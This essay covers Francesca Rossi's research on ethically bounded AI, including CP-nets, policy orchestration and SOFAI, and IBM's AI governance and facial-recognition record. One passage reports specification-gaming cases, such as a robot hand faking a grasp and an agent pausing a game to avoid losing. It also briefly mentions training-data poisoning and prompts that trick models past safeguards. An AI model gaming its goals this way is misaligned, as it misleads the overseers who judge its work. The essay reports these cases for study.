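# Francesca Rossi on AI ethics, governance and value alignment

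## From constraint programming to AI ethics

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist who studies how to build ethical limits into the decisions of AI systems. She taught for more than twenty years at the universities of Pisa and Padova and joined IBM in 2015. She now leads the company's work on responsible AI and co-chairs its internal AI ethics board. From 2022 to 2024 she was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field.

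Most of this work addresses value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue its goals in ways that fit human values. Rossi's version of the problem draws heavily on her earlier field. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) starts from the idea that when people make decisions, moral values, laws and social norms take priority over their preferences. For example, a driver who wants to get home as fast as possible is still bound by the speed limit. On this view, an aligned machine needs a model of what people want, a model of what is acceptable, and a way to put ethics first when the two conflict.

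### Pisa, Padova, Harvard, IBM

According to her CV (Rossi, 2016), Rossi took her first degree at Pisa in 1986 and her doctorate there in 1993, with a thesis called "Constraints and Concurrency". In constraint programming, the programmer states the conditions that a solution must meet, and a general-purpose solver searches for one. She moved to Padova in 1998 and became a full professor in 2001. She was president of the Association for Constraint Programming from 2003 to 2007, and in August 2013 she became president of the trustees of IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. By then her interests had moved from constraints towards preferences, and towards how a group whose members want different things can reach one decision.

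Rossi dates her turn to ethics to 2014–15, when she was a fellow at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study. She called the year "a pivotal moment" on the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024). The institute takes about fifty fellows a year from every discipline and makes them work together, and Rossi was the only computer scientist. In the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she recalls that the other fellows "did not care about my latest theorem" and wanted to know what AI would do to people and society. Until then, she says, she had mostly worked on advancing what AI could do.

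The dates fit this story, though Rossi told it years later and adds that many other researchers took up the same questions around 2015. During the sabbatical she joined the advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and the institute soon funded her project on machine ethics. In October 2015 she went to IBM's research laboratory in New York State, at first on leave from Padova. She told Carnegie Council's interviewer that she chose to move because at a company she could continue doing research and also affect how people use the technology, a combination a university could not offer her.

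IBM made her an IBM Fellow in 2020. Her IBM Research staff page lists her current title as Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, but the biography below it still uses her older title, AI Ethics Global Leader.

### The tools: constraints, preferences and votes

A small example shows the tools Rossi brought to AI ethics. A self-driving car has to choose a route (motorway or country road) and a speed (fast or slow), so there are four possible outcomes.

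A hard constraint is a condition that a decision must satisfy, and the decision either meets it or violates it. The hard constraint "Never drive fast on a country road" rules out one of four outcomes and does not rank the other three.

A decision can meet a soft constraint to different degrees, which is why soft constraints can express preferences. Each one gives a score to every combination of values, and some operation then combines the scores from all the constraints. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, describe two common operations. In a "fuzzy" problem, an outcome is only as good as its lowest score. In a "weighted" problem, each constraint adds a cost and the lowest total wins. Suppose the car's designers score each outcome from 0 to 1 for journey time and for safety, and count any shortfall from 1 as a cost:

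| Outcome | Time | Safety | Lowest score | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway, fast | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Motorway, slow | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Country road, slow | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Country road, fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The fuzzy method selects the slow motorway drive because its worst score is the least bad, while the weighted method selects the fast one. Both methods use the same scores, so whoever picks the method has already made a decision about safety. Loreggia and colleagues recommend the fuzzy method for safety-critical uses because it compares options only by their worst scores.

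People often cannot supply numbers like these. A CP-net (short for conditional preference network) needs only comparisons. Here is one for the car's owner:

- I prefer the motorway to the country road.
- On the motorway, I prefer fast to slow.
- On the country road, I prefer slow to fast.

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, read each such statement with the condition "all else being equal", so that it compares only outcomes that differ in one feature. That is already enough to order all four. On the motorway, fast beats slow. The slow motorway drive beats the slow country drive, because those two differ only in route. On the country road, slow beats fast. Joined together, this gives:

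motorway fast > motorway slow > country slow > country fast

The owner was never asked to compare the slow motorway drive with the fast country drive, which differ in both features, but their ranking follows from the chain. Each step down the chain is a "worsening flip", a change of one feature to a less preferred value. One outcome is preferred to another whenever a series of these flips leads from the first to the second.

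The saving grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 outcomes, but 19 statements are enough if each feature depends on at most one other and none of the dependencies are circular. Finding the best outcome also takes little computation, since one can choose the preferred route and then the preferred speed given that route.

CP-nets have limits that matter in ethics. Suppose the owner prefers the motorway to the country road at any speed, and fast to slow on any road. A fast motorway drive is then best and a slow country drive worst, but the CP-net gives only a partial order, because it doesn't rank a slow motorway drive against a fast country one. An owner who prefers one of those two cannot express it because, as Boutilier and colleagues note, all-else-equal statements imply no position on trade-offs. Many moral dilemmas are trade-offs. Loreggia and colleagues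 add that comparing two given outcomes can take a lot of computation, which may be unacceptable when a machine faces two catastrophic options and has little time.

The remaining tool, preference aggregation, combines the preferences of several people or agents into one decision, as a voting rule does. Rossi had spent years studying the properties of a good rule, such as having no dictator and being hard to manipulate.

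### Why a fair vote can have an unethical result

Suppose the car now has three passengers, all late for a train, and the country road is shorter. All three rank the fast country drive first. Any voting rule that respects unanimity must then select it, so the car speeds through a village even though the vote worked correctly. Giving the villagers votes would help them only if there were enough of them, since a majority can also want something wrong. In *Moral Preferences*, a set of slides from this period, Rossi lists the properties that theorists ask of voting rules, observes that none of them refers to ethics, and concludes that "Rationality does not imply morality".

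*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) starts from this. Its authors had unusually varied backgrounds for a computer science paper. Joshua Greene is a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgment, and John Tasioulas was a philosopher at King's College London. Kristen Brent Venable, of Tulane University, had written a textbook on preferences with Rossi, and Brian Williams, of MIT, worked on robotics and on scheduling under uncertainty.

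The Future of Life Institute funded the work with a grant of $275,000, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*. Rossi's CV lists the grant as running from 2015 to 2018. It was part of a round in which 37 teams were to share $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The paper was one of the winners of the Blue Sky Ideas competition at AAAI's 2016 conference, as Wright (2016) reported in *Great Innovative Idea*. The prize was for an idea, and the paper should be read as one, since its five pages contain no algorithm or experiment.

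Greene and colleagues propose replacing aggregation with a "fusion" of values, ethics and preferences. Fusion would still combine what the members of a group want, but it would keep their preferences consistent with their moral values and never let preferences override ethical principles.

Greene and colleagues leave open the question of whether ethics could be treated as one more voter. In the car example, this fails under simple majority because three passengers outvote the single ethical vote. In her slides, Rossi sketches a different arrangement. Each agent has an ethical ordering of the options as well as a preference ordering, the group has its own shared principles, and preferences decide only among options that are consistent with the ethics. If the ethical ordering excludes the fast country drive, the passengers can still vote on the other three options.

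The paper combines several kinds of ethical condition. Hard constraints express the basic ethical "laws". If the law is that the car must not kill anyone, every scenario in which someone dies is ruled out, however much time it saves. Common-sense morality is looser, so Greene and colleagues propose constraints with priorities that may depend on context, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Some of these constraints are soft, meaning that the agent may override them if a bad individual action still leads to overall good. A plausible example is breaking the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital.

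Any car journey has some chance of killing someone, so a hard rule that required certainty would rule out driving. The paper instead proposes a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of violating an ethical law below a fixed bound. If the bound were one in a million and the fast motorway drive carried a risk of two in a million, the car would have to slow down. Engineers already plan space missions in a similar way, scheduling activities to make the plan as robust as possible against malfunctions. But Greene and colleagues do not give a figure for the bound or discuss who should set it, even though deciding how many deaths per million journeys are tolerable is itself an ethical decision.

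### A model from moral psychology

Rules and risk bounds do not settle how a machine should choose when a rule conflicts with a good consequence. To address this, Greene and colleagues look to the human brain and to the footbridge case from moral philosophy: may you push one person off a bridge if that will save five others? Pushing would save the most lives but break the rule against killing. Most people feel drawn to both answers but, in this case, favor the rule.

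According to the paper, the rule-like response depends on the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, while the calculation of consequences depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with deliberate thought. A third region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, supports a higher-order judgment about which of the two responses to trust.

A machine could copy this two-level structure. At the lower level, one component applies simple rules about actions and another makes limited cost-benefit calculations. At the upper level, another process weighs their results. The system might start by following the rules and learn when it can rely on its own calculations. One agent could contain both levels, or the parts could be divided among several agents. Simple rules reduce the number of options to consider, and the learned weighting adds flexibility without requiring impossible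 calculations or what the paper calls "lifelong moral education".

Greene and colleagues offer this as one example strategy, and their caution is warranted. Evidence about how human brains reach moral judgments does not show that a machine with the same layout would reach good ones. The upper level also has to learn, and they do not say what would count as a correct lesson. They make the same complaint about virtue ethics, the tradition that treats good conduct as a matter of trained character, which they say requires extensive training "with an unknown teaching criterion".

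### The difficulties the paper admits

A more basic problem is that the rule "do not kill" does not specify machine movements. To obey it, a car must work out which movements of its steering, throttle and brakes would amount to killing someone in its current situation. Likewise, to obey "do not lie", a machine must first recognise which statements would be lies. Switching to another ethical theory does not help. A machine that maximises good consequences must be able to represent all the actions open to it, and a virtuous machine must recognise which features of a situation call for which response. Greene and colleagues conclude that all three approaches, fully implemented, "seem to require something like general intelligence", which no machine had in 2016. They point out that human beings have no separate ethical module and use the whole brain for moral judgment.

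This objection applies to more of the paper's own proposals than its authors fully acknowledge. The two-level model narrows the search for an answer, but both lower-level components still need information about what is happening in the street. Hard constraints need it too, because a solver can exclude every scenario in which someone dies only if something else has already identified those scenarios.

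Even with perfect perception, rules can fail in two ways. Sometimes applying them strictly gives a perverse result, as when a car that may never cross a solid line refuses to cross one to get around an injured cyclist. Other times the rules don't cover a situation because nobody foresaw it. *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, a set of progress slides on Rossi's project, lists self-driving cars and crowd-sourced navigation as the chosen scenarios. It describes a hypothetical central system that controls the routes of many cars, whereas today's apps only advise drivers. This is a good candidate for the second kind of failure, because traffic rules written for individual drivers barely address whether such a system may send all of them through the same village.

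Greene and colleagues draw on Aristotle, who thought that a good judge needs both respect for the law and equity, the ability to correct or supplement a rule when applying it strictly would go wrong. They want to clarify the notion of equity before considering how to embed it in a machine. It is hard to see how a constraint could provide equity, because a judge uses equity when the constraints have failed.

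Rossi's next steps stayed closer to what existing tools could express. Loreggia and colleagues matched each tool to a type of ethical theory. Hard constraints fit an ethics of duty fairly well. An action that breaks any constraint is impermissible. If several actions satisfy all the constraints, each is permissible, and if only one does, it is obligatory. For example, if the motorway is closed and the law forbids driving fast on the country road, anyone who has to make the trip is obliged to drive slowly on the country road. Weighted constraints suit utilitarianism, which adds up costs and benefits, and CP-nets suit theories that rank actions without numbers. Loreggia and colleagues concede that Kant's own criteria for sorting actions are very different from lists of forbidden combinations, and suggest separate sets of constraints for separate domains.

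Fusion remained a proposal. In 2018 Rossi and Mattei were still asking how to turn the 2016 approach into concrete mechanisms for teams of people and machines, and both working designs they described were for a single agent.

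## Three designs for keeping AI decisions within ethical limits

In 2018 Rossi and Mattei set a more modest aim than fusion. They called it "ethically bounded" AI: systems that are free to choose how to reach a goal, but only within ethical limits. They wanted to keep the freedom, because a system that finds its own way to a goal can surprise people usefully, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did with a move against the champion Lee Sedol. But the same freedom leads to "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal and misses the point. Rossi and Mattei take several examples from a list collected at DeepMind:

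- A boat in a racing game went in circles, hitting the same reward targets over and over instead of racing.
- A sorting program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted.
- A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping it.
- A game-playing agent paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing.

These are good reasons to want limits, but they are not specifically ethical. The boat's behavior wronged nobody, and a better scoring rule would have fixed the problem. Ethics matters more when the goal is fine but some ways of reaching it are not. For example, a film recommender could earn high ratings by showing children films that their parents object to. Rossi and her co-authors have worked on three designs for keeping a system within limits. The first uses written rules, the second uses examples, and the third decides when a machine should stop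 and reason.

### Rules: how far may preferences stray from ethics?

The rule-based design, from 2018, uses two CP-nets. One holds a person's preferences and the other holds ethical priorities, on the assumption that ethical principles rank options much as preferences do. The machine then needs to know how far the two rankings disagree. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, adapt a standard measure, Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. CP-nets can leave some pairs unranked, so each pair of outcomes adds one of three amounts:

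- 0 if both CP-nets order the pair the same way, or neither orders it;
- 1 if they order it in opposite ways;
- p if only one of them orders it, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net orders gives a distance between 0 and 1.

The measure behaves like a distance only if p is at least 0.5. Suppose CP-net A ranks x above y, B leaves the pair unranked, and C ranks y above x. The direct distance from A to C is 1, and the distance through B is 2p. If p were below 0.5, the path through B would be shorter than the direct one, which a true distance does not allow.

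Take again the car owner who always prefers the motorway and always prefers to drive fast. The ethics CP-net is identical except that it puts slow above fast on a country road. Four outcomes make six pairs:

| Pair | Owner prefers | Ethics ranks higher | Adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway fast, motorway slow | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway fast, country fast | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
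| Motorway fast, country slow | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway slow, country slow | Motorway slow | Motorway slow | 0 |
| Motorway slow, country fast | (unranked) | Motorway slow | p |
| Country fast, country slow | Country fast | Country slow | 1 |

The distance is (1 + p)/6. With p at 0.5, the value that Loreggia and colleagues used in their experiments, it comes to 0.25.

In Rossi and Mattei's design, the agent may follow the owner's preferences if this distance is within a threshold. Otherwise, it works down the owner's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise. A second threshold limits how far the compromise may depart from the ethical priorities. In this example, the agent could follow the owner's preferences with a first threshold of 0.3 but would have to look for a compromise with 0.2. Rossi and Mattei don't suggest a value for either threshold.

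A single distance can also hide the disagreement that matters. Suppose the first threshold is 0.3 and the motorway is closed. The agent can then only choose between driving fast and driving slowly on the country road, where the owner's preference conflicts with the ethical one. But the distance over all six pairs is still 0.25, so the agent is still allowed to follow the owner's preference and speed. The measure weights every reversed pair equally, whether it concerns the colour of the car or the safety of a village.

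The exact distance is also slow to compute. It took about 33 seconds for CP-nets with nine yes-or-no features, which have 512 outcomes and more than 130,000 pairs of outcomes. Loreggia and colleagues devised approximations that took about 27 milliseconds. One of them fills in the missing comparisons by treating some features as more important than others. If route comes before speed in the car example, the owner's unranked pair matches the ethical ranking, only the reversed pair counts, and the distance falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would look for a compromise if it used the exact distance, but would follow the owner's preferences if it used the approximation.

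Loreggia and colleagues report an average error of no more than 10% for this approximation of the distance between CP-nets. It misjudged which of two CP-nets was closer to a third about 9% of the time. They tested it on randomly generated CP-nets because they lacked real data. In *CPMetric* (2018), Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues later trained a neural network to estimate the distance, and it was faster and more accurate than the best earlier approximation. However, this made a learned estimate central to a design whose main attraction was that people could read its rules.

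*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports that conforming to the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as judged by the owner's own preferences. An average like this is reassuring about everyday choices, but it is weaker evidence about the rare ones where preferences and ethics conflict severely.

Somebody also has to write the ethics CP-net, and one option is to base it on what people think. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022), which Rossi co-wrote, models people's moral judgments about when it is acceptable to cut in line. It uses an expanded form of CP-net in which a person can be indifferent about a feature. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) reported in a short summary of the work that the model predicted people's judgments better than standard machine-learning methods did. Such a model can help describe a norm and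 its exceptions, but it can't establish whether the norm is right.

### Examples: learning not to eat ghosts

Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender, built with Balakrishnan and Bouneffouf, that learns a parent's limits from examples, since pointing to a few unsuitable films is easier than writing a rule that covers them all. The parent marks some films as allowed or forbidden when setting up a child's account. The system learns one policy (a rule for picking an action in each situation) from these examples and another from the ratings its recommendations receive. The designer then sets a parameter that controls how much the system follows each policy, anywhere from only the ratings to only the parent's examples.

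A recommender of this kind treats each suggestion as a separate choice. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to tasks where each move affects what can happen next, and tested it on the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot he eats and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 500 if a ghost catches him, and 1 for every step. Two capsules in the maze each make the ghosts "scared" for a while, during which he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers made "don't eat ghosts" the norm for the agent to learn. This is a sensible stand-in for an ethical limit because breaking it earns points and the agent never receives it as an explicit rule.

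One part of the system is an ordinary reward policy, which learned by playing for points. Over 100 games, it averaged 1675.86 points out of a possible total of about 2170.

The constraint policy came from 100 demonstrations of play without eating ghosts. The researchers generated these with another agent instead of human players. They trained that agent with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain behaviour, to estimate the weight given to dots, winning, eating ghosts and losing. A policy trained on those estimates averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. It played well, since the highest possible score without eating ghosts was about 1370.

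An "orchestrator" then chooses, at every step, which of the two policies makes the next move. It learns to choose from a blended reward:

r = λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R)

Here r_R is the game's reward for the step and r_C is the learned reward for respecting the norm. V_R and V_C are the expected future rewards from the resulting position under each policy, and γ discounts them. The user sets λ between 0, where the orchestrator always uses the reward policy, and 1, where it always uses the constraint policy.

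In between, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as λ rose. It ate a lot of ghosts up to λ = 0.215 and almost none above 0.22.

A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, shows why a flip is likely. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to match the overall size of the game's own, so eating a ghost carries a penalty of about 930 under the learned rewards and earns 200 points in the game. If only immediate rewards count, the two balance when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), which gives a λ of about 0.18. As λ rises past that point, the best choice switches from eating every ghost to eating none. The observed flip came at a slightly higher λ, which is unsurprising because the estimate ignores future value.

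The same arithmetic shows that λ determines how large a reward it takes for the agent to break the norm. If the game gave 1,000 points per ghost and nothing else changed, the break-even point would rise to about 0.52, and an agent with λ at 0.4 would have reason to start eating ghosts. This fits poorly with Rossi and Mattei's starting point that ethical principles take priority over preferences. A limit that a large enough reward can override is closer to a heavily weighted preference. Setting λ to 1 removes the problem, but the agent then stops using the reward policy altogether.

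One advantage of the design is transparency, because an observer can see which policy is in use at each moment. At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switched to the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, and then switched back. This is sensible because the agent can break the norm only when there is a scared ghost to eat. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the policies themselves may be hard to interpret.

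### SOFAI: deciding when to think slowly

Each of these designs uses a single technique, either CP-nets or learning, for both preferences and ethics. In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, a 2019 keynote, Rossi and Loreggia considered combining the two techniques. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought, in which "System 1" is quick and intuitive and "System 2" is slow and logical. They said that in people, System 2 also checks whether the actions System 1 prompts are ethical. By analogy, a machine might learn preferences from data and reason about ethics with explicit logic. They posed this as a question and did not claim to have shown that it was the best arrangement.

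The idea grew into SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI". Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, set out how it handles a problem:

1. A fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience and attaches a confidence score.
2. A supervising component makes a quick check. It accepts the answer if there is too little time or memory to do more, or if the confidence is high enough given the reward at stake.
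3. Otherwise it estimates how much better a slow solver would do and what the extra reasoning would cost. If the gain doesn't exceed the cost, it accepts the fast answer after all.
4. If the gain is larger, the slow solver takes over. The system records the result, which gives the fast solver more experience to draw on next time.

Suppose the fast answer would be worth 10 points if things go as expected, and the solver's confidence is 60%. The 2021 version multiplies the two and values the answer at 6. If a slow solver is expected to achieve 9, with a penalty of 2 for using it, the wait is justified because the gain of 3 exceeds the penalty.

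These rules are a reasonable way to save effort, but they leave a gap as an ethical safeguard. They let the system accept an unchecked answer whenever time is short, as it would be when a car is about to hit someone. An ethical check would need its own rule about when the system may skip it.

*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of SOFAI, in which an agent had to cross a grid of 81 squares. The agent lost 4 points for each move and 50 for breaking a constraint, such as entering a forbidden square, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten failed and could send the agent to a random neighbouring square. The combined system scored better and took less time overall than either solver alone. It relied mostly on slow reasoning at first and shifted to fast decisions as it gained experience.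 Ganapini and colleagues also found its routes more human-like, but they judged this against a psychological model of human choice, the same kind of model that drove the slow solver, rather than against routes chosen by people.

In this grid, too, violating a constraint only lowers the score. Ignoring random slips, a planner that maximises its score would make twelve extra moves, losing 48 points, to avoid one violation, but would violate the constraint to save thirteen moves.

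By 2025 the solvers were language models. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) used IBM's Granite 3.3 as the fast solver and DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, as the slow one. Both were small versions with 8 billion parameters. The main change was to the supervisor, which had previously only accepted or rejected the first answer. It now checks the answer, gives the fast model feedback on its errors and lets it try again, up to 15 times in the longest runs, before calling the slow model.

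The researchers compared this system with DeepSeek R1 working alone. One task was to colour the 25 points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. The combined system solved 42% of these problems, and R1 alone solved 2%. On a benchmark of programs with deliberately inserted bugs, the combined system fixed 70% in Python and 73% in C++, compared with 37% and 40% for R1 alone. The paper is inconsistent about speed, describing the reasoning model as faster on average in one passage and slower in another.

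The gains in accuracy are large, but the comparison was uneven because the combined system had an exact checker and could use it repeatedly. In the debugging task, the checker ran each attempt against hidden tests and returned a failing case and the correct output. DeepSeek R1 alone got one attempt and no feedback, so the experiment can't separate the value of the architecture from the value of feedback. This matters a great deal for ethics, because nobody has a test for whether a decision was fair that is comparable to a computer's instant check that two connected points have different colours.

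*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) extends the design to robots that must reach a target without hitting anything. Its supervisor accepts a fast plan only if the plan passes a collision check and reaches the goal, which is much closer to a hard constraint than a confidence score is. But if the slow solver can't find a satisfactory plan in time, the system uses the best fast plan it has, even though that plan failed the check. A robot with ethical limits would need some safe default, such as stopping.

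These experiments support the claim that a supervisor can divide work sensibly between quick and slow methods. None of them tested ethical judgment, so they don't show whether, as the 2019 analogy suggests, slow reasoning would make a machine's decisions more ethical.

### From a maze to the world

The Pac-Man agent learned its norm from examples, but the researchers had chosen the features it learned from. One of the four quantities they gave the learner was "number of ghosts eaten", so it only had to find out that this number mattered. The orchestrator's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues leave learning without hand-made features to future work. In a hospital or on a road there is no ready-made count of indignities or needless risks. Greene and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 2016, when they asked how a machine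 could recognise a killing or a lie. CP-nets depend just as heavily on chosen features, so no statement in the ethics CP-net can protect the village if no feature represents it.

Language models can interpret situations that nobody described in advance. But laboratories now mostly train values into the model itself instead of keeping them in a separate component, so nobody can simply read off the limits it will follow. In Rossi's designs, an engineer can see which limit is in force by inspecting the ethics CP-net or watching the orchestrator switch policies, but the limit covers only what the designers thought to represent.

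Rossi and Mattei also note that a system may exceed ethical limits even if each of its components stays within its own, as when many lawful routes together fill one village with traffic. They would like a guarantee that combining ethically bounded parts produces an ethically bounded system, but consider it more realistic to hope that the behaviour of the parts will reveal something about the whole.

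### Who decides the boundary?

Someone has to choose the inputs to each design: the ethics CP-net and its two thresholds, the demonstrations and λ, or the penalty for entering a forbidden square. The researchers chose them in the experiments, which does no harm when the task is a maze. Loreggia and colleagues suggest hiring as one use for their distance measure. There, the threshold would determine how far a committee's preferences could depart from rules on gender and minority diversity, and an employer, a regulator and a rejected candidate would probably choose different thresholds.

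Rossi and Mattei ask this question and do not claim to have an answer. They doubt that human values can simply be copied into machines, which have abilities people lack but none of the guilt or empathy that supports human conduct. They also note that ethical principles differ between cultures and change over time, so a boundary that suits one place and decade may need revising in another. They propose that scientific associations such as AAAI bring AI researchers together with social scientists and economists to discuss these issues, and that consumer groups, civil society, policymakers and the communities affected also have a say. They do not explain who would decide if these groups disagreed.

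## Rules and institutions: IBM, the Partnership on AI and the European Union

Rossi has spent much of the past decade on committees that face this question in practice. She co-chairs IBM's ethics board, was a director of the Partnership on AI, and belonged to the expert group whose guidelines informed the European Union's AI Act. IBM's board can stop an IBM project, but the Partnership can only make recommendations. The European group could also only advise, though legislators later turned much of its advice into law.

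IBM, which employs Rossi and sells AI to other businesses, has a commercial interest in the rules she argues for. Some of those rules would put duties on IBM's customers that might otherwise fall on IBM, and the company also sells software for complying with them. This is a reason to check her arguments closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### A board that can refuse a sale

After joining IBM, Rossi gathered 40 colleagues to start work on AI ethics, according to Fortune (2021). The effort led to IBM's ethics board, which received its mandate in 2019. Rossi told Carnegie Council that members at first mostly used the board to find out what the others were doing. IBM later restructured the board so that it could make decisions and have the company adopt them.

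The board's members are senior people from every division, including research, products, marketing and legal. Rossi considers their rank important because it lets them carry out the board's decisions in their divisions. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, co-chaired the board with her for its first five years.

A team that wants to sell something risky first goes to a "focal point", the board's representative in the team's business unit. According to IBM's (2024) report on the board's first five years, the review covers the data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether a secondary use could cause harm. If the focal point sees enough risk, the whole board discusses the proposal. The board can approve the sale, with or without restrictions written into the contract, or refuse it. Rossi says the board can refuse because the technology isn't good enough, the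 use is bad, or the client's values don't match IBM's.

IBM deliberately has no external advisory board, because Rossi and her colleagues thought they would learn more by working with many outside organisations than by listening to a few fixed advisers. A committee of senior leaders oversees IBM's internal ethics board and helps set the company's tolerance for risk, as Rossi and Montgomery explain in IBM's account of its governance framework. The five-year report puts the number of suppliers trained in technology ethics at more than 600, but it gives no figure for projects that the board changed or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether refusals are routine or very rare.

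The board applies principles that IBM announced in 2018: AI should augment human intelligence, data belongs to whoever provides it, and AI systems should be transparent and explainable. Rossi says developers could not work from statements this general, so the board produced practical aids such as a method for detecting bias. It also wrote a glossary, because staff around the world were using the same terms with different meanings. IBM's statement of its principles also takes positions on trade, supporting the free flow of data across borders and holding that clients, not governments, should decide where their data is stored. This may be good policy, but one would also expect a company that sells cloud computing to favor it.

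### Facial recognition: a promise and a contract

In 2019 IBM opposed blanket bans on facial recognition. In *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, Montgomery and a colleague distinguished three technologies. Face detection finds a face in an image, and authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks. Facial matching, also called "one-to-many", compares a face with a whole database. They wanted to rule out mass surveillance and racial profiling but accepted police use of matching if forces disclosed it and people checked the results.

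IBM went further in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software, Axios reported in *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). The technology also had a record of bias. IBM's *Foundation models* (2024), a white paper from the ethics board, cites a 2018 study of commercial systems for identifying gender from photographs, including IBM's, in which error rates reached 35% for darker-skinned women.

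Montgomery told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023) that the ethics board was "central" to the withdrawal. If so, the board helped to end a product line, a much bigger step than attaching conditions to a contract. She did not describe what Rossi or any other member had argued.

Six weeks after that testimony, on 28 June 2023, IBM entered into a contract with Britain's Home Office to run a platform that matches fingerprints and faces. The award notice (Home Office, 2023) lists five stages. The third adds a face-matching algorithm to the platform for immigration work, and the fifth is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The notice valued the contract at £65.7 million, later corrected to £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general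 purpose' fear*.

Campaigners accused IBM of breaking its 2020 commitments. In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding quotes Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International, who said that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law. IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the commitments. He said that the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects by matching them against a database, and that it cannot take in video, which is typically needed to scan a crowd.

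Mufti has a case on the wording, since a platform built for one ministry is arguably not "general purpose", and looking up a suspect differs from watching a crowd. But Biometric Update notes that IBM did not specifically define the phrase in its policy paper, so it is hard to say what would have broken the promise. In September 2020, IBM had also described one-to-many systems as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. The contract fits the company's 2019 position, which allowed police matching under supervision, but fits poorly with the impression IBM gave in 2020. Mufti's quoted reply does not mention the ethics board, so it is unclear from it whether the board reviewed the contract or set any conditions.

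### Regulating uses instead of technology

IBM calls its general approach to AI law "precision regulation", which means regulating uses of AI according to their risk rather than regulating the technology itself. Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or build an airplane. Desks and airplanes have different rules because people use them differently, even if the same tool built both. Under IBM's approach, a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face few rules, while a system that helps a bank decide on loans would face many.

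In *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2020, IBM asked that companies appoint a lead AI ethics official, assess the risk of each system, disclose its use, explain important decisions and test for bias. It also suggested that governments offer some protection from liability to companies that adopt recognised standards. By the time of the five-year report, IBM was saying that those who create and deploy AI should be "accountable, not immune to liability". The two positions are compatible, because the protection suggested earlier was only partial, but the emphasis had clearly changed.

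Rossi helped extend the approach to foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, she, Montgomery and Joshua New ask governments to focus on "deployers", the organisations that put AI systems to use. They also want the law to distinguish between business models.

A good argument for regulating the uses of AI is that the harm a system does depends heavily on its setting, which the deployer usually knows best. A hospital, for example, knows which patients its software will affect, while the company that trained the underlying model may not. Rules about uses also stay relevant when the technology changes.

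However, some faults arise before a deployer ever sees the model. The ethics board's own white paper, for which Rossi was an executive sponsor, lists many of them. It groups risks by whether they come from what goes into a model, what comes out, or wider challenges such as legal accountability. It then labels each risk in one of three ways:

- Traditional risks are familiar from earlier AI, such as an attacker planting corrupted examples in the training data.
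- Amplified risks are familiar but worse in foundation models, such as biased training data and outputs that nobody can explain.
- New risks come from the ability to generate content, such as invented facts and prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

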